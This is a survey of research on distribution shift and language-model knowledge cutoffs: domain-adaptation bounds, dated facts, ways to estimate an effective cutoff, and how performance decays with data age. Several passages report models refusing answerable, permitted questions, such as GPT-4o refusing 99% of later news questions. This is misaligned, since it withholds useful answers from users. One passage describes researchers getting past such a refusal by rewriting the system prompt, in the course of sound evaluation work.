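Using a model can also change the data it later receives. This can happen if someone acts on the model's output, the action affects later inputs or outcomes, and those cases come back to the model or its developers. A forecast of tomorrow's rain does not meet the second condition, because acting on the forecast does not change the weather. A spam filter meets all three, because spammers whose messages are blocked rewrite them and send them again.

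Hospitals use models to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of them, made by the company Epic, runs in hundreds of American hospitals, and Cai and colleagues cite a finding that it performed "substantially worse" than Epic claimed. In a hypothetical case, a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the cases, so 30 patients develop it. The share of warnings recorded as correct falls from 60% to 30%, although the model flagged the right patients and its warnings helped prevent 30 cases. A new model trained on these records would underestimate the danger of the warning signs, unless the records also showed who had been treated.

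Machine learning researchers call such predictions "performative". In the notation used earlier, Q now depends on the model f. This makes it hard to compare two models on later data, because the data collected while one model was in use differ from what would have been collected under the other.

Language models can have a similar effect on later models. If people publish a model's answers online, the web text used to train later models may include them. An outdated answer about the war in Ukraine, published in 2023, would then look like evidence from 2023.

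### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Learning theorists have tried to work out how bad a model's error in a new setting can be, given what its developers can measure in advance. The best-known result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that give yes-or-no answers. Let h be such a model, chosen from a set H of possible models, with an error rate of ε_S(h) on the old ("source") data and ε_T(h) on the new ("target") data. Then

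$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

The first term is the old error, which an ordinary test estimates. The middle term measures how far the inputs have moved in ways that matter to models of this type. Any two models in H disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is half of d. Its definition doesn't require the right answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error (old plus new) of any single model in H. It is large if no one model can do well in both periods.

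To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the new data, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the new data than on the old. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

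The worked example shows what each term picks up. Let the questions have yes-or-no answers, and let H contain every possible model:

| What changes | Old error | ½d | λ | Bound on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix only | 10.5% | 30% | 0% | 40.5% | 27% |
| Truth only | 10.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 39% | 39% |
| Both | 10.5% | 30% | 19% | 59.5% | 46% |

If only the correct answers change, the bound is exact, but the entire increase is in λ. The terms a developer could know without new answers still add up to 10.5%, as they did before the war.

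Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that λ is hard to estimate because doing so requires labelled data from the new setting. Anyone with enough of that data would not need to rely on the old model. In their work on classifying Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable, they left λ out. It is probably small there, because "excellent" is praise for both a book and a blender. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the bound by removing a different term and confirms that λ is unavoidable in the worst case.

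The middle term has problems of its own. A developer has only samples of the old and new inputs, so the full theorem adds a margin for sampling error:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

Here d measures how flexible the models in H are (it is not the divergence above), m′ is the number of inputs sampled from each setting, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For the review classifiers, d was 1,601 and m′ was between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With δ at 5%, the margin is 9 or more, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each setting. The authors acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and dropped this term too.

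Even with unlimited data, the divergence tends to be large for flexible models. If two models in H agree on all old inputs and disagree on all new ones, ½d is 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that such bounds are always vacuous when a model can perfectly separate old data from new, and usually vacuous in practice. A large language model could probably separate many 2021 questions from 2023 questions by the names in them. This ability need not cause errors on the newer questions, but the bound still permits them.

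The theory still correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the review experiments. Classifiers trained on product types further from clothing, by an approximate measure of distance, made more errors on clothing reviews.

Rosenfeld and Garg obtain much tighter limits on error by considering only how badly the model in use could do, and their limits held almost without exception on a wide range of image collections. But they assume that the same true labelling applies to old and new data. If the inputs stay the same and the correct labels change, their method would find no discrepancy and put the error in the worked example at about 10.5%, when it is really 39%.

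One can also try to shrink the divergence by training a model to ignore whatever distinguishes old inputs from new. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues) gives an example of a model that does this, has a low error on the old data, and still fails on the new. Reweighting the old data to resemble the new can also fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that reweighting can greatly improve the result in one task and ruin it in another, even when the two tasks can't be told apart from the available data.

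No method can remove this difficulty entirely, because a learner that sees only old data cannot guarantee a low error in each of two possible futures that require different answers (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). If two futures share the same past and the same questions, but every yes-or-no answer is reversed, a model that is wrong 10% of the time in one is wrong 90% of the time in the other. On 23 February 2022, a developer's data were compatible with both a future with a full-scale war in Ukraine and one without. Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about how the world will change. The natural assumption, that things would stay as they were, was wrong for many facts about Ukraine.

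### How a language model stores dated facts

A language model meets concept shift even before its cutoff, because its training text comes from many years and contains answers that were right at different times. If t is the date of a piece of text, a model that does not see t learns a mixture:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,t)$$

Suppose 70% of the training sentences about LeBron James's basketball team name the Cavaliers and 30% name the Lakers. The model minimizes the usual loss by giving the Cavaliers a probability of 70%, whichever team he plays for now. Dhingra and colleagues call this averaging.

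One experiment used a 737-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. Researchers trained one copy on news articles from 2010 to 2018 without dates, another on the same articles with the year at the start of each example, and nine more on a single year each. The test included fill-in-the-blank statements whose answers change over time, such as who coaches Real Madrid. The copy trained without dates did better than the single-year copies on answers that had stayed true for a long time, and worse on those that had lasted less than five years. This is what we would expect if training on several years averages their conflicting answers. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, this copy named Theresa May, who took office in 2016. The copy trained with dates correctly named David Cameron.

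Dates raised scores modestly. On a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with the right answer, the score rose from 28.1 to 29.6 for the years 2010–2018, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for 2019 and 2020, which no copy had trained on. No copy could name an answer that had changed after 2018. The dates only helped the model keep giving the old answers that were still right.

A snapshot also covers some periods better than others. It holds more text from recent years than from distant ones, because the web keeps growing and people update old pages. Dhingra and colleagues worried that a model may therefore fail to memorize facts that were true only in the distant past. Events just before the snapshot can also be under-represented, because people go on writing about them for years afterward. A snapshot from September 2021 would have more text from 2020 than from 2010, but only a few weeks' worth about the Taliban's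 capture of Kabul in August 2021.

A model could make up for some of this by being less confident about facts that are likely to have changed. Dhingra and colleagues tested this with 86 questions about future years, covering things that change often (where an awards show takes place), rarely, or never (where a landmark stands). They measured how widely each model spread its probability over the possible answers. A baseline T5 model without the extra news training was equally confident for every year and every kind of question. Two models with that training, one with dates and one without, were less certain for later years and least certain about the things that change most often. So models need not be overconfident about changeable facts, though 86 hand-written questions are a small test.

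These questions also named the year. Users who ask who chairs the US central bank usually don't mention the year, so a model with fixed parameters receives the same input in 2031 as in 2021, and its confidence cannot fall unless something else in the prompt gives the date. Later models are somewhat cautious about facts that can change. GPT-4, for example, refused to answer most of Vu and colleagues' questions about such facts. But developers can train a model to decline these questions regardless of the probabilities it assigns to the answers, so a refusal is not good evidence that the model has become less sure of the old answer.

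## How can one find out when a model's knowledge ends?

Developers usually publish one cutoff date per model, but the model's knowledge of some subjects may end a year or more earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 as the model's cutoff but warns that its knowledge may be limited to January 2025 in some domains, which it doesn't list. Someone who wants to ask about Ukraine needs the effective cutoff for that subject, meaning the date up to which the model's behaviour shows knowledge of the subject.

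### Why one date is not enough

Even a recent snapshot of the web holds mostly older text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examined the training data for RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA model. The data include a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but also web snapshots with many older copies of the same articles. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

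Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses many. Cheng and colleagues found documents that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded every page hosted on Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia articles that other sites had copied.

Post-training can add newer facts, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote about GPT-4. Some developers now distinguish the date when the training data ends from the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", both January 2026 for that model. When Anthropic gives only a "knowledge cutoff" in its model comparisons, it means the reliable one, so the training data may extend later.

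### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model for its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 35 models with the dates their developers state. GPT-4o, released in 2024, gave October 2023, which matches OpenAI's documentation. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says its data ends in August 2023. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave September 2021, nearly three years before the cutoff OpenAI states.

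Such errors are unsurprising, because a model has no access to a record of when its developers collected the data. It gives whatever date its training has made likely. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) traces where a model's answer comes from when it is asked a related question, what year it is now. The study used OLMo2-1B, a small model with public training data. Before post-training, ten wordings of the question produced years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, all ten produced 2023, the most common year in those examples.

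They then repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they added 200 to every number from 1000 to 9999, the model gave the year as 2223. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, it gave 2021. The answer therefore depends heavily on a fairly small set of fine-tuning examples, used after the model had learned most of its facts. Stated cutoffs may arise in a similar way. ChatGPT gave September 2021 as its cutoff to a great many people, and later models could have learned to repeat the date from transcripts those people published.

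### Quizzing the model on dated events

A quiz tests what a model knows, without relying on what it reports about itself. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from them. They checked every question by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers nobody could reliably have given before the news came out. An example is the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected questions with predictable answers, such as the date of a scheduled holiday.

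Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second language model scored the answers from 0 (no match with the correct answer) to 2 (a full match), and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers put the scores in date order and looked for sudden drops with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). In its usual form for finding shifts in an average, PELT chooses the breaks that minimize

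$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\ \sum_{i\in\text{segment }j}(s_i-\bar s_j)^2+\beta m$$

Here m is the number of breaks, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄_j is the average score in segment j. Extra breaks make the first term smaller because each segment's average fits its scores more closely. The penalty β for each break keeps the algorithm from splitting the data at every random fluctuation.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks in the quiz |
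|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 on news up to late 2024. On later news, its score fell and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%, which supports the developer's cutoff date over the one the model gave. GPT-OSS-120B's average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, so its useful knowledge of the news seems to end ten months before its stated cutoff.

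GPT-3.5 Turbo's second break came about six weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. That fits ChatGPT's patchy knowledge of the war, although the quiz used a later version of GPT-3.5 than the ones people tested in spring 2023.

Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main pre-training data may have ended at the first break, with selective additions afterwards. But a break that appears in many models at once is weak evidence about how any one of them was trained, and in their results 11 models from nine developers have a break on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data within the same two weeks. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have relied on a shared source that began to provide less text. Grok-4 shows no such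 drop, so the later questions were still answerable.

Guessing and grading errors also add noise. One question asked which of two tennis players won a semi-final, and a model could get this right half the time by guessing. The grader could also give a high score to the false reply that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025, because it was reasonable given old data. Neither problem is likely to hide a large drop. But the method works only if the model can answer some of the earlier questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which averaged 0.04, showed no break.

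Refusals are a more serious problem, because a model may refuse a question that it can answer. GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions dated after its break. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, researchers asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. To get past this, they changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, to tell the model that its cutoff was November 2023. It then correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco.

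GPT-4o's answer may be leaked knowledge, because the meeting took place after the model's stated cutoff and was announced only on 8 November. But the press was already discussing a possible November visit in October, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date. A single question can't show which explanation is right. A better test would use many facts that are as hard to guess as the date of an actor's death. It would also tell the model that its cutoff was much later still, to measure how often this leads it to invent an answer.

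### Measuring which version of a document the model predicts best

Cheng and colleagues avoided questions altogether. They measured perplexity, which is low if a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had ten equally likely options.

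One test used monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, it averaged a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every article, excluding the highest and lowest 2.5% of values. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because the set of articles stayed the same, a dip in average perplexity should reflect the versions the model trained on. The result was stable with as few as 100 articles but unreliable with 50.

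Three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia articles from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For RedPajama, perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, almost four years before the date of its full copy. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for near-copies of the articles and matched each one to its closest monthly version. RedPajama had the most near-copies from around the date where perplexity was lowest.

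A model's effective cutoff also depends on how often a document is repeated in the training data. The Pile's makers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff and no sharp minimum. Developers who want a model to favour the newest version of a document may therefore need to repeat it.

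The minimum shows which version dominates, and the model may also have learned from later ones. RedPajama may answer correctly about many facts from 2023 even though its Wikipedia text resembles that of 2019, so someone who took 2019 as the limit of its knowledge would distrust some correct answers. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which developers often withhold.

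News articles are harder to compare because each month brings different ones. The models' perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data end, but the pandemic was also filling the news with new words and subjects then. The researchers tested these articles only on models whose web data ended before 2021, so they couldn't see whether perplexity would also have risen for a model with later data.

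### Reading the date from verb tenses

van Adrichem and colleagues found a quicker test that also relies on probabilities. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of past-tense continuations ("was", "were") with that of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They repeated this for other years. The first year in which the present and future forms are more probable is the model's implied current year.

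For 13 models without post-training, the year implied by the tense method differed from the training cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. Dates from the Wikipedia perplexity method were off by 2.71 years. This comparison is a little unfair, because the most common version of a document may not be the newest. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense method's average error to 0.75 years, but it placed one model's present in January 2029, five years too late. The tense method gives a single date for everything a model learned, so it cannot show that the model's knowledge of one subject ends earlier.

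### Telling a model what date it is

Some developers put the current date in the system prompt. This supplies no new facts, but it could help a model judge how old its knowledge is. van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether supplying the year changes both the year stated in a model's output and the year implied by its verb tenses. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on examples with a system prompt giving the current year as 2023, then tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250 given as the current year. The stated year matched the supplied year in 94.6% of cases, and the implied year matched it in 1.7%. When the fine-tuning prompts omitted the year, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

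The 1.7% match rate is low partly because the test used such an extreme range of years. The year implied by the model's tenses always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 target years, or 3.4%. The model both stated and implied 2029 when the prompt gave that year. When the prompt gave 2223, the model stated 2223, but its tenses implied 2023. In ordinary use, the date in the prompt is only a year or two past the cutoff, which is a much easier case.

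Results varied among larger models. Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, stated the supplied year every time, but their tenses matched it 53.3% and 1.1% of the time, respectively. Stating the date correctly is therefore poor evidence that a model takes it into account in the rest of its output.

### Asking a model to ignore what it learned later

Researchers sometimes want a model to have an earlier cutoff than it does. If a 2026 model could behave as though its data had stopped in September 2021, they could ask it to forecast the events of 2022 and score the forecasts immediately. The simplest approach is to tell the model to assume its knowledge ends on a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well three models follow this instruction.

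On direct questions about events, the models gave the answer appropriate to the earlier date 65% to 81% of the time. They did worse when the question did not mention the later events that affected the answer. An example would be asking for the quickest way from Warsaw to Kyiv as of September 2021, because the model has to ignore the later closure of the airspace without any reminder of the war.

Asai and colleagues tried having the model first restate its assumed cutoff and then recall, in one short sentence, relevant facts and their years. They also tried the common instruction to think step by step. These are the success rates on the indirect questions:

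| Model | Plain instruction | Step by step | Restate and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads a model to bring up relevant facts from after the assumed date, which then influence its answer. Restating and recalling helped all three models, but the models still failed on 30% to 41% of the questions.

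A second experiment asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the assumed cutoff set from zero to nine years before the event, so the correct answer was always "no". Llama answered correctly 72.0% of the time on average with the plain instruction and 89.5% with restating and recalling. However, a model that denied every event would have scored 100%, and the experiment had no cases with the cutoff set after the event to detect this. Even with the better prompt, Llama failed on about one event in ten, so a prompt is a poor substitute for training data that actually stop at the earlier date.

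### The release date as an upper bound

The methods above estimate the extent of a model's knowledge, but none can prove that it includes nothing from after a certain date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends using the model's release date as a strict upper bound on its knowledge. A model cannot have trained on text written after its parameters were fixed, and most developers give a model a new version name if they change its parameters. The paper also discusses allowing a few months after the stated cutoff, which might be enough in practice but provides a weaker guarantee.

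The bound covers only the parameters. Developers can add facts through the system prompt after release. Anthropic reportedly did so with its chat service, whose prompt mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Pęzik and colleagues also consider the release date less reliable for models that run only on the developer's computers, presumably because outsiders can't check that the parameters stayed the same, as they can with a downloaded copy.

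Researchers who build tests from recent material still often rely on stated cutoffs, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-SEARCH*, did when they chose papers published after every model's reported date and left out newer models. Using the release date instead costs less than it once did, because developers now release models sooner after the cutoff. GPT-4 came out 18 months after its stated cutoff, while these four models from 2026 took between three and five:

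| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 months |

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the date for Sonnet 5.5, and also gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives the release month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff for Astra, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the date of its launch, when only selected customers had access.

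These lags apply to the newest knowledge each developer claims. In the domains where Gemini 3.7 Flash's knowledge stops at January 2025, that knowledge was about 19 months old on release, slightly older than GPT-4's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the same two dates for the next version.

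## How fast does performance fall as the training data age?

Users cannot tell from a cutoff date how much worse a model will do a month or five years later. To measure this, it is better to give the same test to two models that differ only in the dates of their training data than to test one model on material from successive dates. Later material may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the model's age. Wang and colleagues' news questions from 2020 and 2023 had this weakness.

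### A stale model against a fresh one

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, ran this experiment at DeepMind with language models of 287 million parameters. They tested the models on 1,000 documents from each month of 2018 and 2019. The stale model was trained on text up to September 2017. The control model was trained on the same amount of text, but from a period that ran to the end of 2019, excluding only the test documents. They repeated the comparison on three collections of documents and measured perplexity (lower is better).

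| Collection | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, stale | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap between the two models widened over the two years in all three collections. Lazaridou and colleagues tracked the relative difference in perplexity because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity for any model. They found the same pattern for other test years, for time gaps of more than two years and for German news. Larger models deteriorated in the same way.

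The increase was greatest where the control had the most text from the test period, so these percentages depend on the control as well as on the stale model. The control trained on articles from the same weeks as the test, probably including other reports of the same events. Nobody can deploy a model like that, so a user's alternative to the stale model is one whose data end a few months ago. The practical disadvantage of two-year-old data is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

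Even so, 6% to 16% looks mild beside the collapse that Vu and colleagues found in GPT-4's accuracy on newer facts. Much of the contrast comes from the measure. Perplexity averages over every word, and most words in a news article are as predictable in 2019 as in 2017. If a share q of the words become k times less probable and the rest stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of

$$k^{\,q},\qquad\text{for example}\quad 20^{0.02}\approx 1.06$$

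A 6% increase in perplexity could mean that one word in fifty has become twenty times less probable. If those words are the names and numbers that answer people's questions, the model could be nearly useless on current affairs while its average score hardly changes.

The stale model's predictions of proper nouns and numbers deteriorated fastest, although common nouns accounted for most of the overall trend because there are so many of them. The model did badly on political figures whose positions had changed, such as Jair Bolsonaro and Mike Pompeo. Perplexity also rose faster for articles about politics and sport than for lifestyle articles.

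Lazaridou and colleagues then picked out 287 words that were common in one news test set but absent from the training text, or at least five times rarer there. One was "Novichok", the nerve agent used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018. The stale model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still within the text the model could draw on, and 2,719 if it was not. A model can evidently copy a new name from its prompt without knowing anything about what the name refers to, so including the name removes only part of the handicap.

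### One model for every year of the web

Thomas and colleagues extended the comparison to more than a decade. They used three collections of web text: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (ending in 2022) and Nemotron-CC (ending in 2024). They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model for each year of each collection, about 35 in all. Every model had the same design and trained on 8.2 billion tokens.

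They then tested the models on text from other years. Let L(s, t) be the average loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

The subtraction matters because some years' text is easier to predict. Web documents became longer and more compressible over the period, so a stale model's raw loss might fall on later text even as the gap between it and a fresh model grew. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so excess loss is the logarithm of the ratio that Lazaridou and colleagues used. Their 16% increase corresponds to an excess loss of about 0.15.

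In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text. It was also higher when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it. For instance, a model trained on 2015 text and tested on 2020 text would tend to have a higher excess loss than one trained on 2020 text and tested on 2015 text. Anyone who uses a model faces the higher loss, because the training data always come first.

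Part of the asymmetry probably arises because the collections date each page by when Common Crawl fetched it, which may be long after it was written. A 2020 crawl therefore contains many pages that already existed in 2015, while a 2015 crawl contains nothing from 2020. Much of each year's test text is also older than its label, so excess loss on text actually written in a given year may well grow faster than these experiments found.

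Some of the drift comes from changes in the text collected rather than changes in the world. Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017 by adding addresses within two links of a million popular sites, so testing a 2016-trained model on the 2018 crawl exposes it to a wider range of websites as well as to later events. Thomas and colleagues also ran a detector of machine-written text on the two collections that extend past 2022. Its estimates were flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose steeply, as did the frequency of telltale phrases such as "rich tapestry". The longer trends began well before then, so machine-written text can explain only some of the recent change. The cause of the drift matters little for predicting a model's loss on next year's crawl, but it matters a great deal for judging how quickly changes in the world make a model out of date.

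The yearly models are also more specialised than the ones people use, which train on many years of text. Thomas and colleagues came closer to normal practice by training pairs of models with the same cutoff, one on all FineWeb text up to that date and the other on only the last five years. The five-year model usually predicted the following year's web text and medical abstracts better. Neither had a clear advantage on scientific preprints, which are mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science.

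In a further experiment, the finished models received a small amount of extra training on medical abstracts or preprints from a single year. Five-year-old text was always less useful than current text. For medicine, the newest year was always best for predicting the next year's text, but for preprints this held in only 12 of 18 cases. Medical writing seems to go out of date faster, at least in the ways that affect a model's loss.

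### Scores that rise with the date

On some tasks, a model does better on later material. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. Neither model could look anything up, and both did better on the later articles. They also tested both models on SCIDOCA, which covers scientific citations from 2012 to 2025. The citations are removed from a paragraph, and the model must match each gap to a paper using a list of titles and abstracts. Both models did worse on the later papers.

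Neither trend measures the effect of ageing alone. The newest StreamingQA article appeared more than five years before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so the model's training data could have covered all of these events. The rise may reflect the greater quantity of web text about recent years. The decline on SCIDOCA may come from the task rather than the model. The list of candidates contains every suitable paper that the source paper cites, so the task gets harder if later papers have longer reference lists.

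Models' recall of world events drops visibly near the training cutoff. *TiEBe* (2025) compared models' accuracy on notable events from four periods and found a marked fall in the last, 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more questions about that period. The models' stated cutoffs ranged from 2023 to August 2024, so for most of them the last period includes events from both before and after the cutoff, and the average doesn't show how steep the fall was. A sudden drop would be expected for events that nobody could have foreseen, because no text describes them until they happen.

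### Medical guidelines

Medical guidelines change more gradually than the news, and researchers disagree about whether models' knowledge of them ends abruptly. In *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, Cacioli and colleagues (2025) generated 363 multiple-choice questions about treatment advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guidelines. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before the newer version, scored 76% and 35%. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which had later data, all scored above 90%. Cacioli and colleagues conclude that the period a model's training data cover drives the improvement, as well as its number of parameters.

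The experiment cannot separate the effect of fresher training data from that of greater capability, because the models with later cutoffs were also more capable. LLaMA-3.3-70B has more than five times as many parameters as LLaMA-2-13B and would probably beat it on a medical exam in which no answer had changed for decades. Neither of the two older models had data recent enough to include the new guideline, yet their scores were 41 percentage points apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 76% also suggests that a capable model could choose many of the right answers without having seen the guideline. A control set of questions about unchanged advice would help. If the newer models gained just as much on those questions, fresher data could not be the main reason for their lead.

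In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how each model's accuracy varied with the date of the medical guideline it was asked about. They generated 721 questions about the differences between successive guidelines from the same professional bodies. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". The current versions dated from 2008 to 2026. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training text because fewer people have had time to cite it.

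The absence of a sharp drop is weaker evidence than it seems. Each guideline year has only 38 questions on average, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, and a moderate step at the cutoff could look much like a gradual decline. A model might also choose a new recommendation without having read it, because the clinical trials behind a guideline usually come out earlier. This design avoids comparing models of different ability, but the questions change from year to year and may have become harder. Only matched experiments like those of Lazaridou and Thomas hold both the questions and the type of model constant.

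All 14 models chose the outdated recommendation more often than the other two wrong answers combined, whereas random errors would have fallen on it a third of the time. GPT-5, for example, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the other two wrong answers only 2.9% combined. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) also found that all eight models it tested on medical knowledge relied on outdated information. A doctor would find such errors harder to spot than random ones because the outdated recommendations were once good advice.

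Refusals again distort the ranking. GPT-4o scored 45%, compared with 60% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because it chose "I don't know" for 37% of the questions. When it chose a recommendation, it chose the current one 83% of the time, compared with 60% for Qwen.

Models also answer questions about superseded advice less accurately. When Guan and colleagues named the year of an older guideline and asked models what it had recommended, accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current version. This fits Dhingra and colleagues' concern that models may fail to retain facts that were true only in the past. It matters to anyone who uses a model to judge whether a doctor's decision in, say, 2015 was reasonable at the time.

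### A model whose data stop in 1930

Most of these experiments span a few years, or a decade or so at most. For a longer range, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They then took short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from the "On This Day" feature of *The New York Times* and measured how surprising the model, talkie, found them. The measure was bits per byte. For a description that takes up B bytes, at roughly one byte per letter, it is

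$$-\frac1B\sum_i \log_2 p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Average surprise rose after the cutoff, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The simplest interpretation is that a model's predictions gradually get worse for about forty years, by which time most of the knowledge that can go out of date has done so. The rest, such as English grammar and the location of Paris, hardly changes.

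Levine and colleagues call this an early attempt, and the shape of the curve is uncertain because the descriptions may differ between decades in ways that affect any model. Some decades' descriptions may contain more unusual names, for instance. A control model trained on recent text could have corrected for this, as one did in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment.

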